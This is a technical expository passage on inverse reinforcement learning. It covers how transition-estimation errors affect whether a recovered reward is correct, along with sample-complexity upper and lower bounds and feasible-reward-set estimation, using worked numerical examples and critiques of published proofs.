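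For example, take an (invented) environment in which the agent has a choice only at the start. The expert goes to a risky state, where it remains at each step with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls into a dead end for good. The alternative leads to a safe state that lasts forever. The learner observes ten steps from the risky state and, as happens in 35% of samples, sees no fall. It concludes that the risky state is permanent too. The expected number of discounted visits to the risky state, counted from arrival, is an entry of the start state's comparison vector, and the mistake inflates it more as γ approaches 1:

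| Discount factor γ | True visits, 1/(1 − 0.9γ) | Estimated visits, 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 100 |

Suppose the reward is 1 in the risky state, 0.6 in the safe state and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The safe state is worth 6. Under the estimated transitions the risky state is worth 10, so the learner accepts the reward. Under the true transitions the risky state is worth only 5.26, so the expert's choice at the start state is not optimal. Both rows of the estimated transitions for the start state are exact, and the error comes from a state that the agent reaches later.

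Komanduru and Honorio bound the damage in general. They expand the inverse as the sum of the powers of γP_a1 and follow the error through each power. If every estimated probability is within ε of the true one, and no row has more than d non-zero entries, then every entry of every F̂ is within

2ε ((d − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²

of its true value. With γ = 0.9 and d = 3, this is 560ε. The ten trials in state 2 had an ε of 0.1, so the bound allows an error of 56 in an entry of F̂, whereas the actual error was 0.1. The gap is so wide because the bound covers environments where a mistake persists from step to step, which it cannot do in the three-state example.

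### Problems that any error can tip

Estimating the transitions can also change whether any non-constant reward is correct. In Komanduru and Honorio's classification, this depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the comparison vectors. If it lies inside, no non-constant reward is correct. If it lies on the boundary, some are, but each has a tie between actions. If it lies outside, some rewards are strictly correct. Constant rewards pass every test under both the estimated and the true transitions, because the rows of both transition matrices sum to 1.

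If the origin is strictly inside or strictly outside the hull, a small enough error leaves it there. On the boundary, an arbitrarily small error can push it either way. To see this, keep the expert's action as before, leading to each of three states with probability 1/3, and change the alternative:

- in state 1, a2 leads to state 2 with probability 2/3 and to state 3 with probability 1/3;
- in state 2, a2 leads to state 1 with probability 2/3 and to state 3 with probability 1/3;
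- in state 3, a2 stays in state 3.

Bellman's condition requires R(1) ≥ R(2) in state 1 and R(2) ≥ R(1) in state 2, so the two rewards must be equal. In state 3, it requires only that they be at least R(3). The reward (1, 1, 0) is therefore correct, but no reward is strictly correct because every correct reward produces ties in states 1 and 2.

Now let the learner try a2 ten times in each of the first two states, with all other rows exact. Ten trials cannot give a frequency of 2/3. The two likeliest counts are seven and six, and the conclusion depends on which ones occur:

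| Times a2 led from state 1 to state 2 | Times a2 led from state 2 to state 1 | Rewards that pass the estimated test, with R(3) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | only the constant reward (0, 0, 0) |
| 6 | 6 | R(2) positive, R(1) between 0.80 and 1.25 times R(2) |
| 6 | 7 | R(2) positive, R(1) between 0.80 and 0.91 times R(2) |

In the first row, the learner finds no useful reward although one exists. In the second, it finds rewards that seem strictly correct although none exist. The third row is the worst, because the estimated test rejects (1, 1, 0) and every non-constant reward that passes is wrong. (The table omits (0, 0, 0) from the other two rows, where it also passes.)

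More trials shrink the errors but don't guarantee a correct reward. The result depends mainly on whether the two frequencies are too high or too low on average, and with many trials both cases are about equally likely. About half of all samples therefore leave only constant rewards, however large the samples are. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that solving a boundary problem would take infinitely many samples. This is true if success must be guaranteed, but a learner may still succeed by chance with fewer. Ng and Russell's program without a penalty returns a correct reward, (1, 1, −1), with six and six, but with six and seven it returns (0.82, 1, −1), which fails in state 1.

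Even when the origin lies outside the hull, a reward can fit the estimated transitions and fail the true ones. In the ten trials that made (1, 0, 0) pass, the origin was outside the hull in both the true problem and the estimated one. The learner needs a reward that passes by a margin too large for the estimation error to eliminate, and the amount of data this requires depends on the largest margin any reward can achieve in the problem.

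### Errors that more data does not remove

So far the trials have come from the true environment, and the estimates have been wrong only because there were too few of them. The learner may instead have collected its trials in a simulator, on another machine, or under conditions that no longer hold. Its estimates then converge to the wrong transition probabilities.

Suppose the trials of a2 in state 2 of the original example come from a faulty simulator, where the probabilities really are (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The chance that the incorrect reward (1, 0, 0) passes the estimated test is then:

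| Trials | Trials from the true environment | Trials from the faulty simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 65% |
| 100 | 9% | 78% |
| 1,000 | below 0.01% | 99% |

With true trials, more data exposes the wrong reward. With simulated ones, more data makes the learner surer of it.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner whose environment differs from the expert's, such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on a different model of car. Their learner looks for policies that visit each state as often as the expert did and chooses the most random of them. It obtains a reward in the process. They compare the policy learned from the mismatched expert with the policy the same method would have learned from an expert in the learner's own environment. Measured by the true reward, the two policies'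 returns differ by at most

γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² × the distance between the two environments.

Here |R|max is the largest absolute reward, and the distance is the largest total difference between corresponding rows of transition probabilities. A learner that builds a simulator of the expert's environment can use the bound to work out how accurate the simulator needs to be.

Viano and colleagues also give an example in which the loss is proportional to the mismatch between the two environments. From the start, action a1 leads to a good state worth 1 per step, and a2 leads to a bad state worth −1 per step. The agent then stays in that state forever. In the expert's environment, a1 leads to the bad state with probability ε, but in the learner's environment it never does. The expert always takes a1 and reaches the bad state only by accident. To match the expert's visits, the learner has to take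 a2 on purpose with probability ε. The mismatch is 2ε, and the learner loses γ/(1 − γ) times that amount. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight because of this example, but with γ = 0.9 the loss is only a tenth of the bound.

The recovered reward is Bellman-correct despite this loss, as long as ε is below 1/2. The learner then takes a1 more often than a2, which requires its reward to value the good state above the bad one, and the expert's policy is optimal for such a reward in both environments. The loss occurs because the learner's method turns the reward into a policy that chooses partly at random, whereas the best policy for the same reward always takes a1. The bound therefore measures how well the learner performs, and a poor result does not show that its reward is incorrect.

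A mismatch can also leave the learner with no policy that matches the expert. If we swap the two environments, the expert always reaches the good state, but the learner can reach it with probability at most 1 − ε. The paper's condition for a matching policy to exist requires only that a set of linear equations have a solution. Here the equations have a solution, so the condition holds, but no policy matches because the solution gives a2 a negative probability.

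The proposed remedy is to train the learner against an opponent that takes control with a chosen probability and makes the worst available move. In the example above, setting that probability to ε removes the loss, because the opponent now causes the accidents and the learner has no reason to imitate them. In tests on five grid worlds, one with a more complicated reward, the standard method's performance fell as the mismatch grew, while the robust method stayed closer to what a learner that knew the true reward could achieve. The robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one when the expert's environment had little noise. It also requires a reasonable guess at the size of the mismatch, because if the opponent is too weak, performance declines much as it does without one.

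*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses what a learner can still infer about the true reward when its assumptions are wrong, in the limit of infinite data, which excludes sampling error. It shows that a learner with the wrong transition probabilities is not guaranteed to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly right model would give nearly the right optimal policies, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the learned reward can rank policies very differently from the true one, however small the error in the transition probabilities.

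In one example, an agent can move in four directions on a grid. On slippery ground, an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. On firm ground, it goes where it intends. Suppose the first of two rewards gives 1 for any movement to the right, while the second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. Both rewards have the opposite sign for the corresponding movements to the left and are zero for straight up or down. On slippery ground, trying to go right gives an average of 1 under either reward, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. The averages also match for the other three actions, so an expert on slippery ground behaves identically under both rewards. On firm ground, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

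The general proof relies on rewards that can depend on where the agent lands as well as on its state and action. When two environments are almost the same, the rewards for different landing places must differ greatly for the small change in probabilities to matter. By contrast, if a fixed reward on states makes F̂_ai · R positive in every inequality, it stays positive under any sufficiently small change in the transition probabilities, because F varies continuously with them. The negative result therefore does not mean that every small modelling error makes a reward incorrect. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their results, provided the true reward remains among those allowed. They also require more than correctness, because they compare the learned reward with the true one. If the expert is optimal, rewards that agree on the best policy can rank other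 policies differently, even when the learner's model is exact.

### Where the transitions are known

In some problems the learner already knows the transition probabilities. When a language model writes text, for example, we can take the state to be the text so far and the action to be the next token, the word or piece of a word that the model appends. The next state is the old text followed by that token, with probability 1. The estimated and true inequalities are then the same, so a reward that satisfies them is correct, although there are too many possible texts to check every inequality. The learner may still be wrong about the expert's policy if it has only samples of the expert's writing. If a user or a search engine replies, the next state includes the reply, and the learner has to estimate the probabilities of possible replies.

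## How much data guarantees a correct reward?

Komanduru and Honorio measure how wide a margin a reward can have in a given problem and give a program that finds the reward with the widest margin. They also calculate how many samples are enough to make that reward correct with high probability.

### The margin of a problem

Doubling a reward doubles every F_ai · R, so rewards can only be compared at a fixed size. Take the size of a reward to be ‖R‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, and set it to 1. The margin of the problem is then

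β = max over R with ‖R‖₁ = 1 of the smallest F_ai · R, over all states i and actions a other than a1.

The best such reward guarantees the expert's action an advantage of γβ in every state. The margin is positive exactly when some reward is strictly correct.

In the three-state example, the comparison vector for states 1 and 3 is (0.133, 0.033, −0.167). Its largest entry in absolute value is 1/6, so no reward of size 1 can score more than 1/6 in those states. The reward (0, 0, −1) scores 1/6 in all three states, so β = 1/6. By the same argument, β cannot exceed the largest absolute entry of any comparison vector in general.

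Komanduru and Honorio's program is

minimise ‖R‖₁ subject to F̂_ai · R ≥ 1 for every state i and every action a other than a1.

They describe it as a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here it separates the estimated comparison vectors from the origin. Like Ng and Russell's program, it can be rewritten as a linear program. The 1 on the right excludes constant rewards, which always score 0. Any other positive number would only rescale the answer.

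Minimising the size at a fixed score is equivalent to maximising the score at a fixed size. If R̂ is the solution, R̂/‖R̂‖₁ has the largest minimum estimated score of any reward of size 1. Ng and Russell's program maximises the sum of the scores instead. Maximising the smallest score is safer, because a reward is incorrect if even one inequality fails.

The earlier learner tried a2 ten times in state 2 and estimated its probabilities as (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) instead of (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). Under those estimates, the wrong reward (1, 0, 0) passed the test, but only by 0.033 in state 2, so it would have to be multiplied by 30 to meet the new constraints, giving it a size of 30. The program instead returns (0, 0, −6), which meets them with a size of 6. Under the true transitions, this reward scores exactly 1 in every state, so it is strictly correct.

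### Why an error of half the margin is harmless

Komanduru and Honorio prove that the program returns a correct reward if every entry of every estimated comparison vector F̂_ai is within ε of its true value and ε ≤ β/2. The proof has four steps.

1. Hölder's inequality bounds a product of two vectors by the largest absolute entry of one times the sum of absolute entries of the other. Replacing F by F̂ therefore changes the score of any reward R by at most ε‖R‖₁.
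2. Let R* be a reward of size 1 that achieves the margin, so that F_ai · R* ≥ β in every inequality. By step 1, F̂_ai · R* ≥ β − ε. If ε is below β, the rescaled reward R*/(β − ε) scores at least 1 in every estimated inequality, so it satisfies the program's constraints.
3. The solution R̂ is the smallest reward that satisfies them, so it is no larger than this one: ‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − ε).
4. Applying step 1 to R̂ gives F_ai · R̂ ≥ 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε).

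The last expression is at least zero when ε ≤ β/2. If ε < β/2, the expression is positive and R̂ is strictly correct.

The method does not require knowing R*. The argument uses R* only to show that a small enough solution exists, and the minimisation then finds one at least as small. If the learner instead picked an arbitrary reward satisfying the constraints, there would be no bound on the reward's size, and step 4 would fail.

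A more accurate estimate preserves more of the score. Komanduru and Honorio show that F_ai · R̂ ≥ c, for any c between 0 and 1, if the error ε is at most β(1 − c)/(2 − c), where β is the margin. An error of at most a third of the margin therefore guarantees at least half the score that the program requires.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-state example, the ten trials left an error of 0.1 in two entries of F̂, which is above β/2 = 0.083. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a correct reward, but the returned reward was correct because both errors concern states 1 and 2, where the reward is zero.

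No fraction of β larger than one half would guarantee a correct reward for every problem. In an invented environment with five states, the expert's action leads to each state with probability 0.2, and a2 leads to them with probabilities 0.04, 0.21, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, whatever the current state. Every comparison vector is (0.16, −0.01, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05), and β is 0.16. Suppose the learner estimates a2's probabilities as 0.13, 0.12, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 in every state. The error is 0.09, just above β/2 = 0.08. State 2 now has the largest estimated entry, 0.08, so the program puts the whole reward there and returns (0, 12.5, 0, 0, 0). The true score of this reward is −0.125 in every state, so the expert's policy is suboptimal in every state. By moving the −0.01 entry closer to zero, one can build such failures with errors as close to β/2 as one likes.

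### From counts to comparison vectors

The theorem concerns errors in F̂, but the learner's data determine the estimated probabilities. Two more steps connect them.

Suppose first that the learner can start in any state and observe m transitions from each state under a given action. Komanduru and Honorio use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far an observed cumulative distribution strays from the true one. Each single probability is the difference of two cumulative ones, so its error is at most twice as large. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated probability for that action is within η of the truth once

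m ≥ (2/η²) log(2n/δ),

where log is the natural logarithm. Halving the error takes four times the data.

By the previous section's bound, errors of size η move an entry of F̂ by at most 2η((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)², where d is the largest number of non-zero probabilities in a row. The errors in one row add up to at most dη. Each further step under the expert's policy can add that much to the error in the chance of being in a given state, so after j steps the error is at most ((j − 1)d + 1)η. The comparison vector is a sum of terms discounted by γʲ, and each term contains three errors: one in the expert's probabilities over j + 1 steps, one in its probabilities over j steps after the alternative action, and one in the alternative's own row. These total at most (2jd + 2)η. Multiplying this total by γʲ and summing over all j gives the formula.

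Setting this quantity to β/2 shows how accurate the estimated probabilities must be:

η ≤ β(1 − γ)² / (4((d − 1)γ + 1)).

Often the learner cannot start wherever it likes. Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume that every state is reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least α. Only a fraction of the samples then concerns any given state. The resulting theorem says that the program returns a correct reward with probability at least 1 − δ if

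m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) × (((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² × log(4nk/δ),

for n states and k actions. This is the version published at the NeurIPS conference. Their preprint has n in place of d, since a row can have at most n non-zero entries. (The preprint's appendix also prints one step of the proof the wrong way round, with a success probability below 1 − δ where the argument needs at least 1 − δ. The theorem itself is unaffected.)

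Komanduru and Honorio ran one of their experiments with seven states, seven actions, γ = 0.1 and a margin of about 0.0032. For δ = 0.05 and the most favourable α, which is 1/7, the factors are:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| 64/β² | 6,250,000 |
| 1/α | 7 |
| (((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)², with d = 7 | 3.90 |
| log(4nk/δ) | 8.27 |
| Product | 1.41 billion |

The proof also draws m samples for each action separately, so the total is closer to ten billion. That total is for a problem with 49 state-action pairs and a discount factor so low that rewards two steps away count for a hundredth of their value.

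With γ = 0.9 and the same margin, the third factor rises from 3.90 to 409,600 and the bound rises to about 148 trillion. For the three-state example, which has a wide margin but a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 3.3 billion samples per action, far more than the example requires. If the learner already knows the expert's rows, the errors in a2's probabilities pass to F̂ unchanged, because one departure has no effect beyond the next state. The simpler formula for direct sampling, with η = β/2 = 1/12, then gives about 1,400 trials of a2 in each state. Nearly all the rest of the bound allows for errors that accumulate from step to step, which cannot happen in this environment.

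### How fast the requirement grows

Komanduru and Honorio summarise the preprint's result as a sample complexity of order n² log(nk), with d² in place of n² in the conference version. In the example above, n² log(nk)/β² is about 19 million, 1/76 of the full bound, and the program succeeded in nearly all their trials with a number of samples of that order. But their summary formula leaves out α, β and γ because they treat them as constants, and α cannot stay constant as n grows.

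If each of n states has probability at least α at the same step, those probabilities add up to at least nα. The total cannot exceed 1, so α is at most 1/n. The factor 1/α is then at least n, and the order becomes n³ log(nk).

The assumption also undermines the improvement from n to d. In the proof, the starting state is fixed, and the expert's action can lead from it to any state. The expert's row for that state then has n non-zero entries, so d equals n. The smaller d gives a better bound only if the learner starts its trajectories in randomly chosen states, as Komanduru and Honorio did in their experiments. The probability α then describes the choice of starting state and still cannot exceed 1/n.

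How β changes with the number of states n depends on the environment. If the expert's action leads to every state with equal probability and the alternative always leads to one particular state, a reward of −1 in that state gives a margin of 1 − 1/n, which grows slightly with n. In other environments, every action scatters the agent so widely that no transition has a probability above, say, 2/n. For a fixed γ, no entry of a comparison vector can then exceed a fixed multiple of 1/n, and neither can β. The factor 1/β² therefore grows at least as fast as n², and the bound at least as fast as n⁵ log(nk).

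So the headline result describes how the bound would grow if adding states made the problem no harder in any other way. A learner also cannot evaluate the bound beforehand, because β depends on the true transitions. Komanduru and Honorio offer a certificate, discussed in a later section, that the learner can compute afterwards from the size of the solution.

### States where the action makes no difference

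A positive margin depends on Komanduru and Honorio's assumption that no comparison vector is zero, which many ordinary environments violate. For example, modellers usually represent the end of a game with an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves whatever it does. All actions there have the same transition probabilities, so F_ai = 0. Duplicate actions, such as two buttons that do the same thing, also make a comparison vector zero.

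For an absorbing state the estimates are exact, because the agent stays put in every trial. The program then contains the constraint 0 ≥ 1 and has no solution, however much data the learner collects. For duplicate actions, the estimated rows differ only by chance, so F̂_ai consists of noise, and the program requires a reward that gives this noise a score of at least 1. As the data accumulate, the noise shrinks and the reward must grow. The reward's margin relative to its size falls about as fast as the estimation error, so more data need not make the reward correct.

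Dropping these constraints solves the problem, because Bellman's condition requires only F_ai · R ≥ 0, which always holds when F_ai is zero. If β is defined over the remaining state-action pairs, the four-step proof still holds without changes, and the resulting reward is correct and strict wherever possible.

The previous section's choice between a risky and a safe state shows the benefit. The agent chooses only at the start, so the start state supplies the only non-zero comparison vector. With γ = 0.9, its entries for the risky state, the dead end and the safe state are 5.26, 4.74 and −10, which makes the margin 10. A learner whose data contain no falls estimates them as 10, 0 and −10. Its largest error, 4.74, is just below half the margin, so the theorem guarantees a correct reward even though the learner's estimated transitions make the risky state permanent. The program can only return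 0.1 for the risky state, −0.1 for the safe one, or a mixture of the two, and all of these are correct.

Dropping a constraint safely requires knowing that the transition probabilities are equal. This may be clear from the rules of a game, but it can't be established from a finite sample, since a state that the agent leaves once in a million steps looks absorbing for a long time. If a learner drops a pair whose true comparison vector has small entries, none above η in absolute value, the returned reward may violate that pair's inequality, by at most η‖R̂‖₁. The expert's action is then nearly optimal in that state, but the reward is not correct.

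### How few samples could be enough

The bounds so far give the amount of data that suffices for one program. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much any method needs. They build a family of problems that look almost alike, but no two share a strictly correct reward. Returning a strictly correct reward therefore amounts to identifying the problem, which requires enough information to distinguish it from the others.

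Every problem in the family has n states and two actions, and the expert's action a1 always leads to each state with probability 1/n. The problems differ in where a2 leads. Komanduru and Honorio start from a spherical code, a set of points on a sphere that keep a minimum angle from one another. The points are the corners of a solid with flat faces, and each face, joined to the centre, spans a cone. The cones overlap only at their edges. For each cone, they choose transition probabilities for a2 that make the cone the feasible reward set, apart from constants, which can always be added to a reward.

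Both main results use the smallest such solid, which has n faces. One version of this case can be described without geometry. In problem i, action a2 moves a small probability q to state i from another state. That other state depends on where the agent is, and every state other than i gives up probability in at least one case. The expert's action is then strictly better everywhere only if state i has a lower reward than every other state. There are n problems, one for each possible lowest-reward state, and the learner has to find out which state a2 moves probability to.

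Fano's inequality turns this into a bound. If all N problems in a family are equally likely, any method names the wrong one with probability at least

1 − (I + log 2)/log N,

where I is the amount of information the samples carry about which problem it is. When the problems are nearly alike, each transition carries very little. Write ε for the length of the difference between a row of a2 and the corresponding row of a1, which is √2 q in the version above. Komanduru and Honorio bound the information per transition by 2nε²/(1 − nε). So m has to be large before I comes near log N.

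With ε set to 1/√(2n(n − 1)), every method fails at least half the time, averaged over the family, unless m exceeds

(n − 1)(½ log n − log 2)(1 − √(n/(2(n − 1)))) + 1.

This lower bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of states. Its constants are small, so for 100 states it shows only that 47 samples or fewer are too few. For four states or fewer it gives no useful bound, because ½ log n is then at most log 2.

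A second result leaves ε free and states the bound in terms of the margin β = ε/√(n − 2), giving an order of log n/(n²β²). With β fixed, this would fall as n rises, but in this family the limit on ε forces β to shrink at least as fast as n^(−3/2), so the bound is again at least of order n log n.

The conversion from ε to β is loose in the version with a single worst state. A reward of −1 in state i achieves a margin of exactly q = ε/√2 in every state, and no reward of size 1 does better. The true margin is therefore q, which is larger than ε/√(n − 2) once n exceeds 4. In terms of the true margin, the same argument gives a stronger bound, of order log n/(nβ²), and the margin shrinks only at the rate 1/n.

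For seven states and β = 0.0032, about 370 samples are too few according to the published formula, and about 950 are too few according to the stronger one. The upper bound for this margin with seven actions was 1.41 billion samples. Komanduru and Honorio report that the methods they tested succeeded in fewer than half the trials with sample counts near or below the published figure, which is consistent with both bounds.

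Both bounds grow as 1/β², so a narrow margin does require more data. The bounds differ in how they depend on the number of states, n. For a fixed γ, two actions and α = 1/n, the upper bound is of order n³ log n/β² and the lower bound is of order log n/(nβ²), so they differ by a factor of n⁴. The lower bound also doesn't depend on γ or the number of actions, so it cannot show whether the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ in the upper bound is necessary.

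The lower bound on the data needed applies only to strictly correct rewards, since a constant reward is correct in every problem of the family and requires no data. The bound can fairly be compared with the half-margin theorem, which also concerns strictly correct rewards and guarantees one whenever the error is below β/2.

### Continuous states

Some states, such as a car's position or speed, are continuous. There is then one inequality for each of infinitely many states, and no learner can count transitions from all of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) extends the program and its proof to this case. The states are the numbers from −1 to 1, there are finitely many actions, and the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. The learner can also choose any state and sample the next state after an action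 there, so α does not appear.

They describe functions of the state by an orthonormal basis, a list of functions φ₁, φ₂, … such as suitably scaled sines and cosines, from which one can build other functions as weighted sums. The reward becomes a list of weights w, with R(s) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(s). The transition probabilities for action a become a table Z_a, with

P_a(s′ | s) = Σ φᵢ(s′) Z_a(i,j) φⱼ(s), summed over all i and j.

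The entries of Z_a are weights, not probabilities, and may be negative. Even so, multiplying the tables follows the agent over several steps, just as with transition matrices. The expert's policy is the only optimal one exactly when

w · F_a φ(s) > 0 for every state s and every action a other than a1,

where F_a = Σ γʳ Z_a1ʳ (Z_a1 − Z_a), summed over r = 0, 1, 2, …, and φ(s) lists the values of the basis functions at s. Restricting rewards to weighted sums of the basis loses nothing. Any remaining part of a reward averages to zero over the next state under every action, so it never affects a choice.

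To estimate a table, the learner draws starting states uniformly, observes one transition from each, and averages the products φᵢ(s′)φⱼ(s). Doubling the average gives an unbiased estimate of Z_a(i,j), because the uniform density on an interval of length 2 is one half. The learner estimates only the first K rows and columns and treats the rest as zero. It then minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights w, subject to w · F̂_a φ(s) ≥ 1 at each point s of a grid. The grid is fine enough that every state lies within distance c of a grid point.

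The score could still dip below zero between the grid points. To rule this out, Dexter and colleagues assume that for weights of total size 1, the score changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. The four-step proof then works as before, except that the gaps in the grid use up cρ of the margin. The error in F̂ now has to be below (β − cρ)/2 instead of β/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program returns a correct reward if

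m ≥ 512/((β − cρ)² (½ − γΔ)⁴) × K² log(2K²k/δ),

where k is again the number of actions, provided the first factor is at least 32 (otherwise 32 takes its place). The entries that the learner ignores must be small enough, which some finite K always ensures. And Δ, a bound on the sum of the absolute entries in any row of a table, has to be below 1/(2γ).

That last requirement is very restrictive. A function that is constant over all states has the same expected value after any transition, so multiplying its weights by Z_a must return the same weights. If every row's absolute sum were below 1, the multiplication would shrink them. Hence Δ is at least 1 for any basis that can represent a constant with finite total weight, including sines and cosines with a constant term. For these bases, the condition Δ < 1/(2γ) requires γ to be below ½, so the guarantee covers only agents that value a reward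 one step away less than half as much as an immediate one.

For a basis of sines and cosines, Dexter and colleagues derive a simpler result. If a certain sixth-order derivative of the transition density is small enough, on the order of (1/β³) log(1/(βδ)) samples suffice. The proof requires Δ to be below 1/(4γ), and hence γ to be below ¼, but the derivative condition cannot guarantee this bound on Δ. If an action leads to every state with equal density, the derivative is zero, and the lemma would imply that Δ is arbitrarily small. But with a properly scaled basis, the first entry in the table for that action is 1. Differentiation removes the constant part of the density, so a bound on the derivative does not limit the constant part.

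The guarantee doesn't cover their main experiment either. They generated problems with three actions and random polynomial transition densities, and ran the program many times for different values of m and K. According to the theorem, the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the failure rate, should grow linearly with m/K², and it did. But they used γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45, and for that γ the theorem requires Δ below 0.71. The formula still produces a number because it raises the negative quantity ½ − γΔ to the fourth power. The linear growth is evidence that the method works in some cases the proof doesn't cover.

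It is also unclear what counted as success. As printed, the test checks the returned weights at 100 points against F̂, the estimate that the program had already used, though F̂ may be a misprint for F. Dexter and colleagues also ran a separate check that does not depend on the estimates. For several problems, they simulated six steps from each of 100 starting states, averaged 6,000 samples, and found that the expert's action earned more than any other from every starting state.

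The size of the grid and the number of basis functions grow exponentially with the number of continuous dimensions. Dexter and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the state splits into low-dimensional parts that change independently of one another given the action. They show that one can then solve the problem for each part separately and add up the rewards. A reward on a single part can be enough for correctness. If it makes the expert's action strictly better than every other action in all states of that part, it also does so in the whole environment when the other parts have zero reward.

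## How well can the whole set of correct rewards be estimated?

The half-margin theorem covers a single reward chosen by a single program, and another rule for choosing a reward would need its own proof. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues avoided this by estimating the whole feasible reward set and choosing a reward later, and much of the later theory does the same. If the expert is optimal, the set contains its true reward, which a program that returns one reward may discard. Finding one correct reward is also trivial without further requirements, because the zero reward is correct for every expert, as Zhao, Wang and Bai point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2024).

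In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. The estimated set is close to the true one, but the rewards in it may still violate Bellman's condition.

### How estimation errors move the set

Every correct reward has the form V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a), where A is the penalty for departing from the expert. Take a correct reward r with its V and A. Replace the true transition probabilities by the estimated ones, and set A to zero for every action that the learner believes the expert takes. The result r̂ belongs to the estimated set, and in each state and action it differs from r by at most

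γ |Σ (P(s′ | s,a) − P̂(s′ | s,a)) V(s′)|,

plus A(s,a) if the learner wrongly believes that the expert takes a in s. This is the error-propagation theorem of Metelli and colleagues.

The first term is the error in the expected value of the next state. The absolute value is taken after summing, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, unlike in the looser bound quoted earlier. In the three-state example, the wrong reward (1, 0, 0) passed because the estimates from ten trials were off by 0.1 for two of a2's probabilities in state 2. With γ = 0.9, the expert's values under this reward are 4, 3 and 3. Applied from the estimated set to the true one, the theorem shows that a correct reward lies within 0.9 × |0.1 × 4 − 0.1 × 3| = 0.09 of this reward. The looser bound gives 0.63.

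The second term becomes zero once the learner has seen the expert act in every state, because the learner then attributes to the expert only actions the expert takes. In the other direction, from the estimated set to the true one, the learner must have seen every action the expert takes. The two requirements are the same if the expert takes only one action in each state. How often the expert takes each action doesn't matter, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions.

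If every reward is at most Rmax in absolute value, every V is at most Rmax/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so the first term is at most γRmax/(1 − γ) times the total error in the row of probabilities. Metelli and colleagues also give Rmax/(1 − γ) as the bound for A. That bound holds for non-negative rewards, but it doubles if rewards can be negative, because one action may lead to a reward of Rmax at every step and another to −Rmax at every step.

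The neighbour r̂ may exceed Rmax. In a second paper, from 2023, Metelli and colleagues fix this for tasks that end after H steps and have rewards between −1 and 1. Let ρ be the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of the number of steps left times the error, where the error is the total error in the row, plus 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert takes the action. Dividing r̂ by 1 + ρ brings it within the limits, and the distance is then at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

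The construction works only because the reward can depend on the action. If the reward depends only on the state, an arbitrarily small estimation error can change the set a lot. In an example from the 2023 paper, two actions each lead to either state "+" or state "−", and the expert's action leads to "+" slightly more often. A reward of 1 for "+" and −1 for "−" is correct. If the estimates make the expert's action slightly less likely to reach "+" than the alternative, the estimated set contains only rewards that are at least as high for "−" as for "+". The nearest of these is 0 for both states, which is a distance of 1 from the original reward. (The inequality printed in the paper points the other way, which would leave the original reward in the estimated set.) If the reward can depend on the action, adding a tiny bonus for the expert's action is enough to put it in the estimated set.

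### A close reward can still be wrong

Suppose r is correct and r̂ is within ε of it in every state and action. Any policy's total reward then changes by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ) when r̂ replaces r. Let π be the best policy for r̂. Under r̂, π earns at most ε/(1 − γ) more than under r, where it earns no more than the expert. The expert in turn earns at most ε/(1 − γ) less under r̂ than under r. Hence

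V^π(s) − V^expert(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ), with both values computed under r̂.

So closeness limits the expert's suboptimality gap, which is how much less value its policy earns than the best policy for the candidate reward. For the wrong reward (1, 0, 0), the distance of 0.09 limits the gap to 1.8. The actual gap is 0.20 from state 2 and 0.15 from the other two states, compared with expert values of 3 and 4.

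The factor of 2 can't be improved in general. For example, a reward function that assigns −ε to the expert's actions and ε to all others is within ε of the zero reward, which is correct. But it makes the expert's policy the worst possible, with a value exactly 2ε/(1 − γ) below the optimum. The example also shows that a distance between rewards means little without a scale, because every sufficiently small reward is close to the zero reward.

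If the learner knows the expert's policy, an estimated reward is correct when it penalizes every departure from that policy by a large enough margin. Let η be the largest value of the first error term for a reward from the estimated set. Under the true transition probabilities, the expert's value differs from V by at most η/(1 − γ), and the value of any other action exceeds V(s) − A(s,a) by at most the same amount. The reward is therefore correct if every penalty A(s,a) is at least 2η/(1 − γ). The estimated set also contains rewards with penalties down to zero, so unless the estimates are exact, some of its members lack this guarantee however much data the learner has.

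### Distances between sets, and the data they require

Most of this work compares the estimated set with the correct one using some version of the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. If only the distances from correct rewards to estimated ones counted, an estimated set containing every possible reward would have zero error. Papers differ in how they measure the distance between two rewards and in what data the learner can collect.

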